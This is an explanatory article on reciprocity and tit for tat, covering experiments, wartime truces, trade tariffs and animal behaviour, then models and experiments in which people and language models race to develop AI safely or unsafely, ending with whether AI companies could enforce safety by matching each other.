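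When the benefit of cooperation was 1.5 times its cost, always defect was the only equilibrium. Tit for tat narrowly failed to deter defection because a cooperative move returned only about 0.98 units for each unit it cost. That return is the chance of another round (0.875) times the factor by which errors weaken reciprocation (1 − 2/8, or 0.75) times the benefit (1.5). People cooperated in 32% of rounds in that condition and in 49% to 61% of rounds in the other three.

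Players were also more lenient when errors were possible. After a partner's first defection, they kept cooperating 63% to 77% of the time in the conditions that allowed cooperative equilibria, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. About 65% used strategies based on more than the previous round, compared with 28% without errors. The most common cooperative strategies were tit for two tats, a version that responds with two defections, and versions of grim trigger that start defecting only after two or three defections. Lenient strategies were among the most successful in these games, although tit for two tats is easy to exploit.

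This patience had limits. Once cooperation had broken down, players who had started out cooperative returned to it in only 18% to 33% of the following rounds. When b was four times c, overall cooperation was 78% without errors and 82% when one move in 16 went wrong, but 59% when one in eight did. A substantial number of people in every condition always defected, even where this earned them little. These players had only about eleven games in which to learn a better strategy. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one replication, from 2016, which also found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

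Fudenberg and colleagues chose b = 4c so that win-stay, lose-shift would be an equilibrium despite the errors. Evolutionary simulations favour the strategy under such conditions, but few people used it. Rossetti and Hilbe find little support for it in other experiments either. They suggest that it is counterintuitive, because after a single defection it returns to cooperation only through mutual defection, which a partner could easily mistake for hostility. They conclude that theory predicts well when people will cooperate in games without a known end, but has trouble predicting which strategies they will use. This is a problem for the evolutionary models, because a simulation can produce the right amount of cooperation through behaviour that people rarely show.

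### Facing an extortioner

An extortioner's victim earns most by giving in, but refusing can hurt the extortioner more than the victim. To test how people respond, Christian Hilbe and colleagues matched them in 2014 with a program that played either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate program outscored all its human opponents but earned less than the generous program, because people refused to cooperate fully with it even though this lowered their own earnings.

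Two years later, Zhijian Wang and colleagues got a different result in longer games, where participants knew they were playing against a computer. People eventually cooperated about as much with the extortionate program as with the generous one, and the extortionate program came out ahead. The two findings are compatible, because people who know their opponent is a program have little reason to expect it to give in. Resentment probably also matters less against a machine. Extortion should therefore be harder to sustain between people than the second experiment alone suggests.

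### Truces between the trenches

Axelrod's best-known example from outside the laboratory is trench warfare in the First World War. He drew on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of letters, diaries and veterans' recollections to describe how British and German units in quiet sectors of the Western Front avoided harming each other. Soldiers held their fire at mealtimes, and gunners shelled the same spots at the same hours so that the other side could keep clear. If one side broke the understanding, the other retaliated, often with two or three shots for each one received.

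Axelrod interpreted the informal truces between opposing trenches in the First World War as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side gained by weakening an enemy it might later have to fight in earnest, but both preferred a quiet sector to a deadly one. The same small units faced each other for weeks, so δ, the weight on future rounds, was high. Commanders eventually broke the truces by ordering raids. Soldiers could fake a bombardment by aiming badly, but they could not fake a raid because headquarters expected prisoners or bodies.

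The statistician Andrew Gelman objects that the individual soldier had little to gain from firing. Shooting drew attention and return fire, and one dead enemy hardly altered the soldier's chances in a later battle. If keeping quiet was the safest choice, there was no temptation to defect and no dilemma for reciprocity to solve. We would then have to explain why soldiers fought, and the main reason would be their officers. The retaliation does suggest that the truces needed some enforcement. But Axelrod reconstructed the two sides' payoffs himself, and nothing in the record can confirm them.

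### Tariffs answered in kind

Governments' moves in a trade dispute are easier to date and measure. In April 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods in quick succession. The table gives the rates they announced, excluding tariffs already in force.

| 2025 | United States on Chinese goods | China on American goods |
|---|---|---|
| **2–4 April** | 34% | 34% |
| **8–9 April** | 84% | 84% |
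| **9–11 April** | 125% | 125% |
| **12 May** | 10% | 10% |

China matched each increase within about two days, and in May the two governments lowered their rates together. This is the pattern of tit for tat, including the quick return to lower tariffs. But matching did not deter the first increase or the two that followed. It may even have provoked the later two, since Washington presented the second increase as a response to Chinese retaliation. It is also unclear from the rates whether matching brought about the settlement, because China had also restricted exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers depended on, and tariffs above 100% were stopping much of the trade between the two countries.

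It is also unclear how well the prisoner's dilemma describes such a dispute. A government that wants to protect its industries may prefer mutual tariffs to free trade, and in that case a threat to respond in kind cannot deter it. The loss from mutual tariffs can be small for a large economy. Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues estimated that the tariffs and retaliation of 2018 cost the United States about $7.2 billion in the short run, or 0.04% of its national income, after counting tariff revenue and the gains of protected producers.

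### Animals

Sticklebacks, small fish that live in shoals, approach a predator to inspect it, often in pairs. The one in front learns about the danger and runs the greater risk. In 1987 Manfred Milinski put single sticklebacks in a tank with a larger fish behind glass and used mirrors to simulate a companion. One mirror made the companion seem to swim alongside, and an angled one made it seem to fall behind. The sticklebacks went closer to the predator when the companion seemed to stay alongside, as would be expected if they were playing tit for tat. But a fish that just likes to stay near others would do the same. Critics also doubted that inspecting a predator is a sacrifice, since a fish might gain enough from what it learns to approach alone.

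Vampire bats provide stronger evidence. A bat that finds no blood for two or three nights can starve, and roost-mates that have fed will often regurgitate some of their meal for it. Over two years, Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson withheld food from individual bats in a captive colony for a night at a time to see which others would feed them. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated. The amount of food a bat had received from another was about eight and a half times as good as relatedness at predicting how much it gave that bat. This is still a correlation, and bats that spend a lot of time together may feed each other for other reasons. In a later experiment, though, Carter and colleagues put unfamiliar bats together and found that they groomed each other first and began to share food only later. This would limit what a bat could lose to a partner that gave nothing back.

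Many biologists think strict reciprocity is rare in animals other than humans. Peter Hammerstein and Tim Clutton-Brock have argued that most supposed cases are help for relatives or by-product benefits. Impatience may partly explain why reciprocity is rare. David Stephens and colleagues had blue jays play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food, and the birds sustained cooperation with a reciprocating partner only when the food accumulated over several rounds before they could eat it. An animal that gives little weight to future food has a low δ, even if it often meets the same partner.

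Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reciprocity. Few animals have been shown to respond to each act in kind, as tit for tat does. The flycatchers that refused to help neighbours who had not helped them are among the clearer cases. If reciprocity only requires giving more to those who have given more over months or years, the bats qualify, and so do many primates that exchange grooming.

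## Copying a rival's safety choice in models of an AI race

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) may also face a repeated dilemma. Checking a system for dangerous faults takes time and money, so a company that skips the checks can release its products sooner. If its rivals would respond by skipping theirs, that threat might keep all the companies doing the checks, much as tit for tat deters defection in the donation game.

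*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that includes this kind of threat. Developers compete for supremacy in some field of AI, and the first to reach it wins a large prize. Nobody has good data on such races, so the model works out what would follow from certain assumptions. The journal version adds that believing a race exists can be enough to create one.

### The rules of the race

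Two developers each have W steps to complete. In every round, each of them chooses to work safely or unsafely, with these consequences:

- **Speed.** A safe developer completes one step per round and an unsafe one completes s steps, where s is greater than 1.
- **Cost.** Working safely costs k per round. Working unsafely costs nothing.
- **Market.** The developers' products earn m per round in total, which the two share in proportion to their speed.
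- **Prize.** The first to complete W steps wins B. If both finish together, they split it.
- **Setback.** An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability is p for a developer that is unsafe in every round, half of p for one that is unsafe in half the rounds, and so on.
- **Detection.** In each round, an unsafe developer is found out with probability d and earns nothing from the market in that round. A safe rival then gets the whole market.

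Han and colleagues mostly use m = 4, k = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. With these values and no detection, a developer earns the following amounts per round, excluding the prize and the setback risk.

| | The other is safe | The other is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer is safe** | 4/2 − 1 = 1 | 4/2.5 − 1 = 0.6 |
| **The developer is unsafe** | 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4 | 4/2 = 2 |

The model has three strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe are unconditional, while Conditionally Safe is tit for tat, with safe work counting as cooperation. Developers tend to imitate those who earn more, as in the population models described earlier.

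Two conventions affect the results. Payoffs are averages per round, so a prize counts for more if it comes sooner. Han and colleagues call an outcome collectively better if it gives the developers a higher average payoff, and they don't count harm to the public. Including that harm would make safety worth having at lower values of p, but it wouldn't give developers any more reason to choose it.

### A short race

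If W is 100, the prize is worth 100 per round to a safe developer who wins it alone, and the market payoffs hardly matter. Two safe developers split the prize and earn about B/(2W) per round each. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they finish s times as fast and keep their earnings with probability 1 − p. Safety is better for both if

B/(2W) > (1 − p)sB/(2W), or p > 1 − 1/s.

With s = 1.5, this means a setback risk above 0.33.

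Which behaviour spreads depends on what happens when the two kinds of developer meet. The unsafe one always finishes first, so it gets the whole prize unless it suffers a setback, and the safe one gets none of it. In a population split evenly between Always Safe and Always Unsafe, safe developers earn more only if

B/(2W) > (1 − p)(sB/W + sB/(2W)), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

This is the condition for Always Safe to be risk-dominant, and with s = 1.5, p must be above 0.78 to meet it. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, the developers would all be better off working safely, but imitation leads them to work unsafely. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. In their simulations of 100 developers, unsafe development dominated at p = 0.6 and safe development at p = 0.9, as the two formulas predict.

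The lower limit depends on the first of the two conventions. If the developers cared about the total they won and not how soon they won it, s would drop out of both formulas. Safety would then be collectively better at any p above zero, but risk-dominant only when p is above 2/3.

### Why copying fails in a short race

Conditionally Safe has the same limit as Always Safe, 1 − 1/(3s). The table shows why, using average payoffs per round for W = 100, p = 0.6 and no detection.

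| Earned per round by | against Always Safe | against Always Unsafe | against Conditionally Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 51 | 0.6 | 51 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 61.0 | 30.8 | 60.8 |
| **Conditionally Safe** | 51 | 2.0 | 51 |

An unsafe developer gains a lead of half a step in the first round. Conditionally Safe then only matches its speed, so it never closes the gap. The unsafe developer finishes first, after 67 rounds, and takes the prize. Over those rounds, copying lowers the unsafe developer's market earnings by about 26, which is trivial next to a prize of 10,000.

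Unlike a defection in the donation game, the first unsafe round of a short race gains almost everything there is to win, and the copier cannot reverse that gain later. Although the race has many rounds, it works like a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the dilemma's notation, the table's payoffs for safe and unsafe development are T = 61, R = 51, P = 30.8 and S = 0.6, which satisfy the defining order T > R > P > S. The same order holds for any p between 0.33 and 0.67.

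Reciprocity could still work between races if the same two developers were likely enough to meet in another race of the same kind, since each could copy what the other did in the last one. With these payoffs, the earlier condition δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) requires only about a one in three chance of another race. But if winning brings supremacy, the loser may be unable to compete again.

The model's three strategies also leave out the most dangerous opponent, a developer that turns unsafe just before the finish. Suppose it works safely for 97 rounds and unsafely in rounds 98 and 99. It completes its hundredth step in round 99, while Conditionally Safe, which copies it one round late, is half a step short. The developer was unsafe in only two of 99 rounds, so its setback risk is about 2% of p. Under the model's own rules, neither safe strategy can deter this late sprint at any value of p, which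 is the familiar problem of a known last round.

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) instead let the race end at random, with a fixed probability after each round, so nobody can plan around the final round. They report that adding a conditional strategy, which copies a rival's safety choice, still neither changes the dynamics nor improves safety. They contrast this with the usual results for direct reciprocity in repeated social dilemmas.

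### A long race

When W is a million, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the market payoffs decide the outcome. Copying now has plenty of time to work, but two unsafe developers earn 2 each and two safe ones only 1, because the unsafe pair save the cost of safety and still share the same market. The market payoffs therefore do not form a prisoner's dilemma.

By copying an unsafe rival, a developer lowers the rival's market payoff from 2.4 to 2. That is still twice what the rival would earn if both were safe, so copying punishes it only if the setback risk is high enough. Two developers who are always unsafe keep an average of 2(1 − p) each. Safety is therefore collectively better if

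1 > 2(1 − p), or p > 0.5.

In general the limit is 2k/m.

Above that limit, copying a rival's safety choice helps keep unsafe developers out. At p = 0.55, two safe developers earn 1 each. An unsafe developer averages more than that against Always Safe (2.4 × 0.45 = 1.08) but less against Conditionally Safe (2 × 0.45 = 0.90). Always Safe can keep out an unsafe newcomer only when p is above 0.58, while Conditionally Safe can do so from 0.5 upward. The long race is a true prisoner's dilemma only between these two values. At a lower p, mutual safety is not the better outcome, and at a higher p, being unsafe no longer beats being safe against a safe rival.

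### Whether the copier risks a setback

In the long race, Always Safe earns 1 from its own kind and 0.6 from unsafe developers, who earn 2.4(1 − p) from it and 2(1 − p) from each other. It is risk-dominant if

1 + 0.6 > (1 − p)(2.4 + 2), or p > 0.64.

The result for Conditionally Safe depends on a detail of the payoff table in Han and colleagues. Against Always Unsafe, Conditionally Safe is unsafe in every round but the first. The table gives it the full market payoff of 2 for those rounds, without multiplying by 1 − p. The condition is then

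1 + 2 > (1 − p)(2 + 2), or p > 0.25.

If the copier bears the same setback risk as the developer it copies, the condition becomes

1 + 2(1 − p) > (1 − p)(2 + 2), or p > 0.5.

The paper's supplement derives its limits from the same table, and the later study of incentives reprints the copier's payoffs unchanged. The omission conflicts with the paper's statement that setback risk rises with how often a participant ignores safety. It does fit the later study's wording, which ties the risk to the winning team's conduct, because a copier never wins against Always Unsafe. But in a long race almost all the income comes from the market, and a company that sells unchecked products for years can suffer a setback without finishing first. The higher figure therefore seems more realistic.

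The table gives the minimum setback risk for each result at different chances of detection.

| Chance of detection per round | Safety is collectively better | Always Safe is risk-dominant | Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant, no setback risk when copying | Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant, full risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
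| 0.5 | 0.33 | any risk | 0.17 | 0.33 |

With the full risk, Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant exactly when safety is collectively better. In a long race, a Conditionally Safe player facing Always Unsafe soon earns the same as its opponent, so risk dominance depends on how well each strategy does when both players use it.

This affects one of the paper's main policy conclusions. Han and colleagues found that in some long races developers are safer than is good for them, and suggested that policymakers encourage risk-taking there. Without detection, this zone runs from p = 0.25 to p = 0.5, but only because copiers escape the setback risk. If copiers bear that risk, the zone disappears without detection, but part of it remains with moderate detection, because Always Safe is then risk-dominant at setback risks too low for safety to be collectively better.

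Detection also makes copying less attractive. A developer that stays safe gets the whole market when its unsafe rival is found out, but one that has copied the rival may be found out too. If the chance of detection is above about 43%, staying safe against an unsafe rival earns more than copying it, even before counting the copier's risk of a setback.

In the long race, a longer penalty makes detection more effective. If an unsafe developer who is caught loses its market income for a large share of the remaining rounds, the result is the same as if detection were certain. In the short race, neither the chance of detection nor the length of the penalty matters much, because both affect only market income and the developer still wins the prize.

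### More developers and shared setbacks

With more than two developers, the dilemma zone of the short race grows. Safe developers in a group of N get a share of the prize only if everyone in the group is safe. An unsafe developer wins outright if it is the only one, and otherwise splits the prize with the others who were unsafe. Averaging over every possible mix gives the condition for either safe strategy to be risk-dominant,

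p > 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)).

At s = 1.5, the limit rises from 0.78 with two developers to 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten, while safety is still collectively better from 0.33 upward. In the group version, Conditionally Safe stays safe only if everyone was safe in the previous round, which is the strictest threshold rule for reciprocity in groups. It does no better than Always Safe, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

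In the long race, who bears the setback risk matters much more as the group grows. Without detection, the limit for Conditionally Safe is k/m if copiers escape the risk and Nk/m if they bear it. With five developers, m = 6 and k = 1, these limits are 0.17 and 0.83. This suggests that copying would sustain safety at quite a small setback risk if copiers escape it, but only at a very high one if they bear it.

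Han and colleagues also considered setbacks that spread, so that a safe developer loses some or all of its earnings when an unsafe rival suffers a setback. This works against safety, because it reduces the safe developers' income without adding to the risk that the unsafe ones face. It changes nothing in the short race, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has almost no earnings to lose. In the long race without detection, the limit for Always Safe rises from 0.64 to 0.74 if the safe developer loses all of its earnings.

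It also raises the limit for Conditionally Safe from 0.25 to 0.5. This matches the earlier figure because a copier who loses everything in its rival's setback is in the same position as one with an equal setback risk of its own. The higher limit therefore also applies if setbacks would hit all developers at once.

### When some developers have more rivals

In the basic model, any two developers are equally likely to compete. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks, where each competes only with its neighbours. When each developer had four or eight neighbours on a square grid, the results were almost the same as in the basic model.

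By contrast, unsafe development became less common in scale-free networks, where most developers have a few rivals and a few have very many. This held for almost all combinations of speed and setback risk, in both short and long races. The effect was stronger when a developer's rivals also tended to compete with each other. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators might influence a whole industry by focusing on a few well-connected companies.

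Real AI companies differ greatly in size and influence, so this result is more hopeful than the basic model's. However, the simulations did not test reciprocity, because they included only Always Safe and Always Unsafe. A developer with many rivals would also have to decide which to copy, and it could not reward one and punish another with a single choice between safe and unsafe work.

### Sanctions and rewards

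Copying fails in the short race because it does not reduce the unsafe developer's lead. In their study of incentives, Han and colleagues therefore gave safe developers ways to change a rival's speed. A safe developer could slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting its misconduct or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

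Suppose a sanction slows both developers by the same amount. If that amount is at least s steps per round, neither makes any further progress, so nobody wins the prize. Sanctioning is then risk-dominant over unsafe development whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, which covers the whole dilemma zone. A weaker sanction helps less. At s = 1.5 and W = 100, if both are slowed by 0.75 steps per round, the unsafe developer still wins, but it takes about 132 rounds instead of 67, and the limit on p falls from 0.78 to 0.67.

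Sanctions are most effective when they slow the target much more than the sanctioner. If a sanction slows the unsafe developer from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5 and the safe one only from 1 to 0.8, the safe developer overtakes and wins. Han and colleagues warn that a sanction this strong also suppresses unsafe development when p is low and the developers would be better off taking the risk. This objection is weaker than it appears because their measure leaves out harm to the public.

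Rewards have a different weakness. Let g be the speed a safe rival gains from a reward and h the speed the giver loses. Rewarding is risk-dominant over unsafe development if

p > 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s).

With g = 3 and h = 1.5, the limit at s = 1.5 is 0.44. But a developer playing Always Safe accepts the help and gives none, so it finishes ahead of the developers who reward it and wins the prize. Rewarders therefore remain rare, though they make it easier for safe developers to replace unsafe ones. In the dilemma zone, sanctions generally worked at least as well as rewards, except where rewards took a lot from the giver but helped the recipient far more.

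Sanctions have a milder version of the same problem. When everyone develops safely, sanctioners and Always Safe players earn the same, so drift can replace one with the other. In part of the dilemma zone, the population then cycles from unsafe development to sanctioning to Always Safe and back, much like the earlier cycle through tit for tat.

### Race models of 2026

More recent work shares the concern that competition makes developers less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites several models of international technology races, including one by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026). In these models, uncertainty, limited information and rivalry can lead to risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

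Copying plays a larger role in Fernández Domingos and Han's own model. It uses the same market payoffs as above (1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2), with a prize of 100. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins. Only a developer who wins or ties can suffer a setback. The model adds a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies its rival.

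The results depend on the maximum setback risk, p. At p = 0.1 and p = 0.6, everyone developing unsafely is an equilibrium. At p = 0.9, Conditionally Safe is the only strategy that is an equilibrium when everyone uses it. Results are similar in evolutionary simulations with strong selection, where Always Unsafe is most successful at p = 0.1, the copier that starts unsafe at p = 0.6, and Conditionally Safe at p = 0.9.

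At p = 0.6, the main threat to Conditionally Safe is the copier that starts unsafe. It would earn about 62 against a Conditionally Safe developer, whereas two Conditionally Safe developers expect to earn 59 each and Always Unsafe would earn only about 47 against one of them. After the copier's first move, the two developers take turns being unsafe, so the copier carries only about half the maximum risk. It is ahead after every odd-numbered round and level after every even-numbered one.

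The success of Conditionally Safe at p = 0.9 also depends on the assumption that losers face no setbacks. If everyone is unsafe, each developer expects to earn (18 + 50) × 0.1 = 6.8. A Conditionally Safe newcomer loses the race but keeps the full 16.6 it earns from the market. An Always Safe newcomer would earn only 5.4, so copying is what lets safe development get started here. But if losers bore the setback risk of their own unsafe rounds, the Conditionally Safe newcomer would expect only about 3.3, and universal unsafe development would remain an equilibrium even at a maximum setback risk of 90%.

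## How people and language models respond to an unsafe rival

In the race models, researchers assume certain strategies and calculate which ones succeed. Two experiments reported in 2026 instead recorded actual choices, made by people in one and by language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in the other. Both used the version of the race that Fernández Domingos and Han adapted from Han and colleagues. Unsafe work advances a player 1.5 steps per round, compared with one step for safe work, and it earns more in that round whatever the rival does.

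### The experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online. Many ran out of time or failed a test on the rules, so the main analysis covers 338. Each participant ran a company in a race against another participant's company to develop an unnamed technology. In every round, both simultaneously chose safe or unsafe work. They could see each other's earlier moves and the state of the race.

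The races followed the rules of the researchers' model. Each lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. A single round paid at most 2.4 points, or about 5p, so the prize mattered far more than market earnings. The maximum setback risk for winners was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Mutual safety was better for the players only in the two higher-risk groups. At 10% risk, two companies that were always unsafe could expect a slightly higher payoff than two that were always safe.

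Participants chose unsafe work 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other groups. The researchers had preregistered predictions that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction.

The higher rate in the 10% group is weak evidence that risk mattered. The researchers added this group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference between the 10% group and each of the others is statistically significant in a simple comparison of averages, but not once the analysis accounts for nationality, other personal characteristics, and the influence that the two members of a pair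 have on each other.

### What the rival's last move predicted

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a choice vary with several factors at once. The strongest predictor was the rival's previous move. The odds that a participant would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. Someone who is unsafe half the time after a safe move would be unsafe about 70% of the time after an unsafe one.

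This does not show that the rival's move caused the response, because nobody assigned the rivals' moves at random. If two participants both become less careful as the race goes on, without paying attention to each other, each one's unsafe moves will still tend to follow the other's, which looks like copying. The rival's last move may also be a reply to something the participant did earlier.

Differences between pairs can also make participants seem to respond to an unsafe rival, and a second analysis in the paper, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, suggests that this happened. In a level race, when participants had just played safe, their odds of playing unsafe next were 1.3 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe as if the rival had been safe, compared with 1.9 times in the main analysis. The lower estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical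 significance.

Researchers could test for copying more directly by pairing participants with a program that moves at random. They would still need to find out why people copy. A participant may want to punish the rival, avoid losing ground, or do what seems normal. Copying for any of these reasons could deter a rival who expects it, but the results do not show whether anyone stayed safe because they feared being copied.

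The researchers who later tested language models also reanalysed these data. Their estimates for the main regression almost matched the originals, which confirms the calculation but adds no new participants. They also tried to predict people's choices from five facts about the state of the race. The rival's last move was by far the most useful of the five, but the predictions scored only 54% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. People may tend to copy their rival, but most of the variation in their choices has some other source.

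### Whether falling behind makes people less safe

Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that people took more risks when they were behind. The regression supports this only in some situations. If both companies had been safe in the previous round, each full step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. After making an unsafe move themselves, participants who were further ahead were, if anything, more likely to make another. With all situations combined, position had no clear relationship with unsafe play.

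Position is hard to interpret because it depends entirely on past choices. A company is ahead exactly when it has been unsafe in more rounds than its rival. People inclined to work unsafely therefore tend to be ahead, which could hide a tendency to take risks to catch up.

### Starting unsafe and then copying

Many participants were unsafe in the first round and responded to their rival afterwards. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a strategy to their model that starts unsafe and then copies its rival's previous move. They call it Conditionally Antisocial Safe, and it is the race version of suspicious tit for tat. Because they chose it after seeing the data, its resemblance to the participants' behaviour is not independent support for the model.

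A Conditionally Safe developer plays safe in the first round, so against Always Unsafe it stays half a step behind for the rest of the race and loses the prize. A developer that starts unsafe and then copies its rival stays level and gets half the prize.

A copier that starts unsafe wins the whole prize against Always Safe. It gains half a step in round 1, returns to safe work, and keeps its lead to the end. Since it was unsafe only once, its setback risk averages about 12% even when the maximum is 90%. It can expect about 97 points at that maximum, compared with 59 for a developer that is safe throughout. Always Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

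The table gives expected points per developer and then the strategy that does best in the evolutionary model under strong selection. The last two rows compare the model's predictions with what people did.

| Maximum setback risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start safe and copy, against Always Unsafe** | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| **Start unsafe and copy, against Always Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
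| **Two copiers that both start safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Two copiers that both start unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Most successful strategy** | Always Unsafe | Start unsafe and copy | Conditionally Safe |
| **Unsafe choices in the model** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **Unsafe choices by participants** | 64% | 56% | 56% |

At 60%, the copier that starts unsafe does better than Always Unsafe because it goes back to safe work when its rival is safe. Its expected score against Always Safe is about 102 points, compared with 49 for Always Unsafe. But once this copier is common, it mostly meets others like itself, and nearly all development is unsafe. At 90%, Conditionally Safe does best because losers suffer no setback.

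Developers who copy each other's choices can stay unsafe as consistently as they can stay safe. Two copiers that start unsafe never stop. Each would return to safe work one round after the other did, but neither goes first because that would mean falling half a step behind. From round 2 on, they follow the same rule as two Conditionally Safe developers, yet at 90% they earn 7 points each, compared with 59 for each Conditionally Safe developer.

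The model predicts a sudden change between 60% and 90% that did not occur among the participants. Fernández Domingos and Han fit the data better with a version of the model in which players try random strategies more often. They report that this version reproduces a drop in unsafe play at 90%, but the participants' average rates show no such drop between 60% and 90%.

### Language models in the same race

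In August 2026, a team that again included Han reported an experiment with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Most were small and inexpensive, but they also included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In the main comparison, two copies of the same model raced each other, and each model supplied 60 players. The prompt assigned each copy the role of a company executive, and the basic version gave the executive no particular character.

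For five of the models, the researchers report how often the players were unsafe at each risk level. Each figure comes from only ten races.

| Maximum setback risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
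| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The two Claude models were safer than people on average. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people. At every risk level, people ranged from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, while copies of the same model behaved much more alike.

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it responded differently to the rival. The rival's last move accounted for only 7% of the information that helped predict the model's choices, compared with 48% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51%.

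Claude Opus 5 scored 43%, but the researchers do not regard this as reciprocity. It chose the unsafe option in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. Both copies did this, so each copy's move matched the other's previous move even if neither was responding to the other. The same problem could affect the figure for Claude Sonnet 5, though its choices were less uniform.

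Changing the prompt could affect the models' behaviour more than changing the risk level did. When the researchers described the executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the choice of gamble before the race was almost unrelated to unsafe play. A description in a prompt works as an instruction, so the results do not show that a model has a fixed attitude to safety in every race.

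It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers put 685 test questions to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, which may have done better.

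In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33% when it was last. With a prompt describing a risk-loving executive, it was unsafe more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). The researchers suggest that this reversal happened because companies that are often unsafe end up in front, a problem that also affects the results on position among people.

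### Why self-play is not enough

Races between copies of a model can show how often it works unsafely under a given prompt, and whether this changes with the risk. They are a poor test of reciprocity, because if both copies stay safe throughout, the race doesn't show how either would respond to an unsafe move.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested models against scripted partners in a different game. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone may lose whatever they have kept. In groups of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about an equal share whenever there was any risk of loss. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, even though contributing could only leave them with less.

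These models adapted poorly to their partners. When five scripted partners contributed nothing, the target was out of reach, and when the partners always contributed the maximum, they reached it on their own. The best reply in both cases was to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently. Huynh and colleagues also asked all five models, in separate questions, which of two plans would earn more. Several answered correctly and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

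Only one of these five models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was also among the seven in the main race comparison, and copying is not the best reply in a shared-pool game. The results therefore do not show how models would treat an unsafe rival in a race. A direct test would pair each model with a scripted company that turns unsafe partway through and later returns to safe work, to see whether the model follows both changes.

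## Could developers hold each other to safety by matching

Suppose each AI company would drop a safeguard when a rival dropped one, and restore it when the rival did. No company would then gain by being the first to cut corners, just as nobody gains by cheating a tit-for-tat player in a long enough game. For this argument to work, five premises must hold:

1. The companies will keep facing the same choice, with no known round that decides everything.
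2. Each would rather have everyone be careful than have everyone rush.
3. Each learns of the others' safety choices soon enough to respond.
4. The response hurts the company that provoked it, and does more than add a second unsafe developer.
5. There are few enough companies to tell which one is to blame.

The companies' published policies, and their conduct in the autumn of 2026, provide some evidence on all five.

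### What the companies have promised

A company can match a rival upward, by adopting a safeguard the rival has adopted, or downward, by dropping one because the rival did. A company playing tit for tat does both, so it rewards a rival for adding safeguards and threatens to punish it for dropping them.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy provided for neither. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This pledge did not depend on what rivals did, so it corresponds to Always Safe in the race models.

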